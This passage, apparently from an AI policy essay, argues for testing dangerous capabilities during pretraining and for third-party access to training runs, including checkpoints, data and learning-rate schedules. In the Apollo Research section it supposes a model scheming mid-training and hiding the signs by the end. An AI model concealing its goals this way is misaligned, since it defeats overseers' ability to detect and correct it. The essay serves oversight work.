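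Commercial models also show large gains on a fixed base. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* presents a coding model built on Kimi K2.5, the same open checkpoint the company used for its previous model. It scored 63.2% on Cursor's own benchmark, up from 52.2%, and 69.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, up from 61.7%. According to *RL Environments and RL for Science*, from the analyst newsletter SemiAnalysis, OpenAI improved its flagship models for 18 months through post-training alone on the GPT-4o base. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its capabilities index grew almost twice as fast from April 2024 as in the two years before. The speedup roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models and reinforcement learning, though the timing alone does not prove that they caused it.

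The quality of the base model still affects what post-training can achieve. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training a smaller model on three different amounts of code, then giving each version the same kind of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Versions with a lower loss beforehand earned more reward afterwards. However, there were only three versions, and they differed in the amount of training, not in learning-rate decay. A broader comparison, *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026), finds that the best scores reached after post-training rise consistently with pretraining compute, while the scores of base models often do not. A base model that scores poorly can therefore still be a strong starting point for post-training.

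The mathematics results may not carry over to other dangerous fields either. Hassid and colleagues note that competition mathematics and code need little knowledge of the world, and their mathematics models did poorly on code. Helping someone build a biological weapon would presumably depend more on facts learned in pretraining.

Reinforcement learning may also take a model past the base model's best attempts, so evaluators cannot treat those attempts as an upper limit. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) says reinforcement learning mostly sharpens reasoning that the base model already has, but that long training can expand it. In Cursor's run, the average score and the best of several attempts both rose, which suggests that the model learned to solve new problems.

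Even if post-training adds most of the ability, the finished base model is a hazard before post-training starts. Staff can use it, thieves can copy it, and either can fine-tune it. Hassid and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 100 billion tokens, equal to 0.4% of a 25-trillion-token run, and the pretrained models made most of their gains in the first half of that fine-tuning. Composer shows that a company can turn another developer's base model into a strong agent, although Cursor put 85% of Composer 2.5's compute into additional training, nearly six times as much as went into the base.

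The objection is therefore a good reason to continue testing into post-training and to fine-tune the second branch before its full evaluation, but not to wait until post-training to start testing.

### What outsiders would need to see

Governments and independent evaluators could follow such a calendar only if they had access to the run. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) proposes that outsiders examine training as well as the final model. The proposal covers post-training and focuses mainly on scheming, in which an AI secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. A model might show signs of scheming halfway through training and hide them by the end. The reason to test early for dangerous capabilities is different, because a test of the finished model may measure them accurately but leave no time to prepare.

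Apollo Research describes three kinds of access, all of which would also be useful in pretraining. In one, checkpoint evaluations, the developer either runs outside evaluators' tests and returns the results or lets the evaluators query the checkpoints directly. Apollo prefers direct access because the evaluators can follow up on what they find. Before the decay, the evaluators would need tests of merged models and decay branches as well as raw checkpoints.

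The second kind, data inspection, would have to cover the mixture before and after 20 trillion tokens, particularly any text on biology or computer security. To protect the data, outsiders could send the developer instructions for an AI grader. The developer would then run the grader on the data and return the scores.

In a process review, the developer shares a record of its decisions during training, including where it branched the run and which datasets it added. For pretraining, that record should include the learning-rate schedule, because without it an outsider can't tell how much of the decay was complete at a given checkpoint.

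Developers may be reluctant to share the schedule. Apollo Research distinguishes secrets that are valuable only in bulk, such as training data, from those that fit into a few sentences. Developers can protect bulk data by limiting how much leaves their computers, but a short secret such as the schedule depends mainly on confidentiality agreements. The developer could disclose only each checkpoint's learning rate as a percentage of the peak, along with the planned dates of the decay and any data changes. Evaluators could then place a checkpoint on the calendar without knowing the peak.

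Apollo Research also suggests starting with older runs, where leaks would do less damage. With checkpoints from before and after an old run's decay, outsiders could measure the late gain on tests of dangerous capabilities. Nobody has published that measurement for a leading model. Much of this work can happen during training, so it need not delay a release. Apollo Research argues elsewhere that without deeper access, governments and outside evaluators may soon find it hard to verify safety claims about loss of control.

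Outsiders could partly check the learning-rate schedule a developer gave them by merging neighbouring checkpoints on the developer's computers. If merging a supposedly fully decayed checkpoint with its neighbours raised the score by several points, its learning rate was probably still high.
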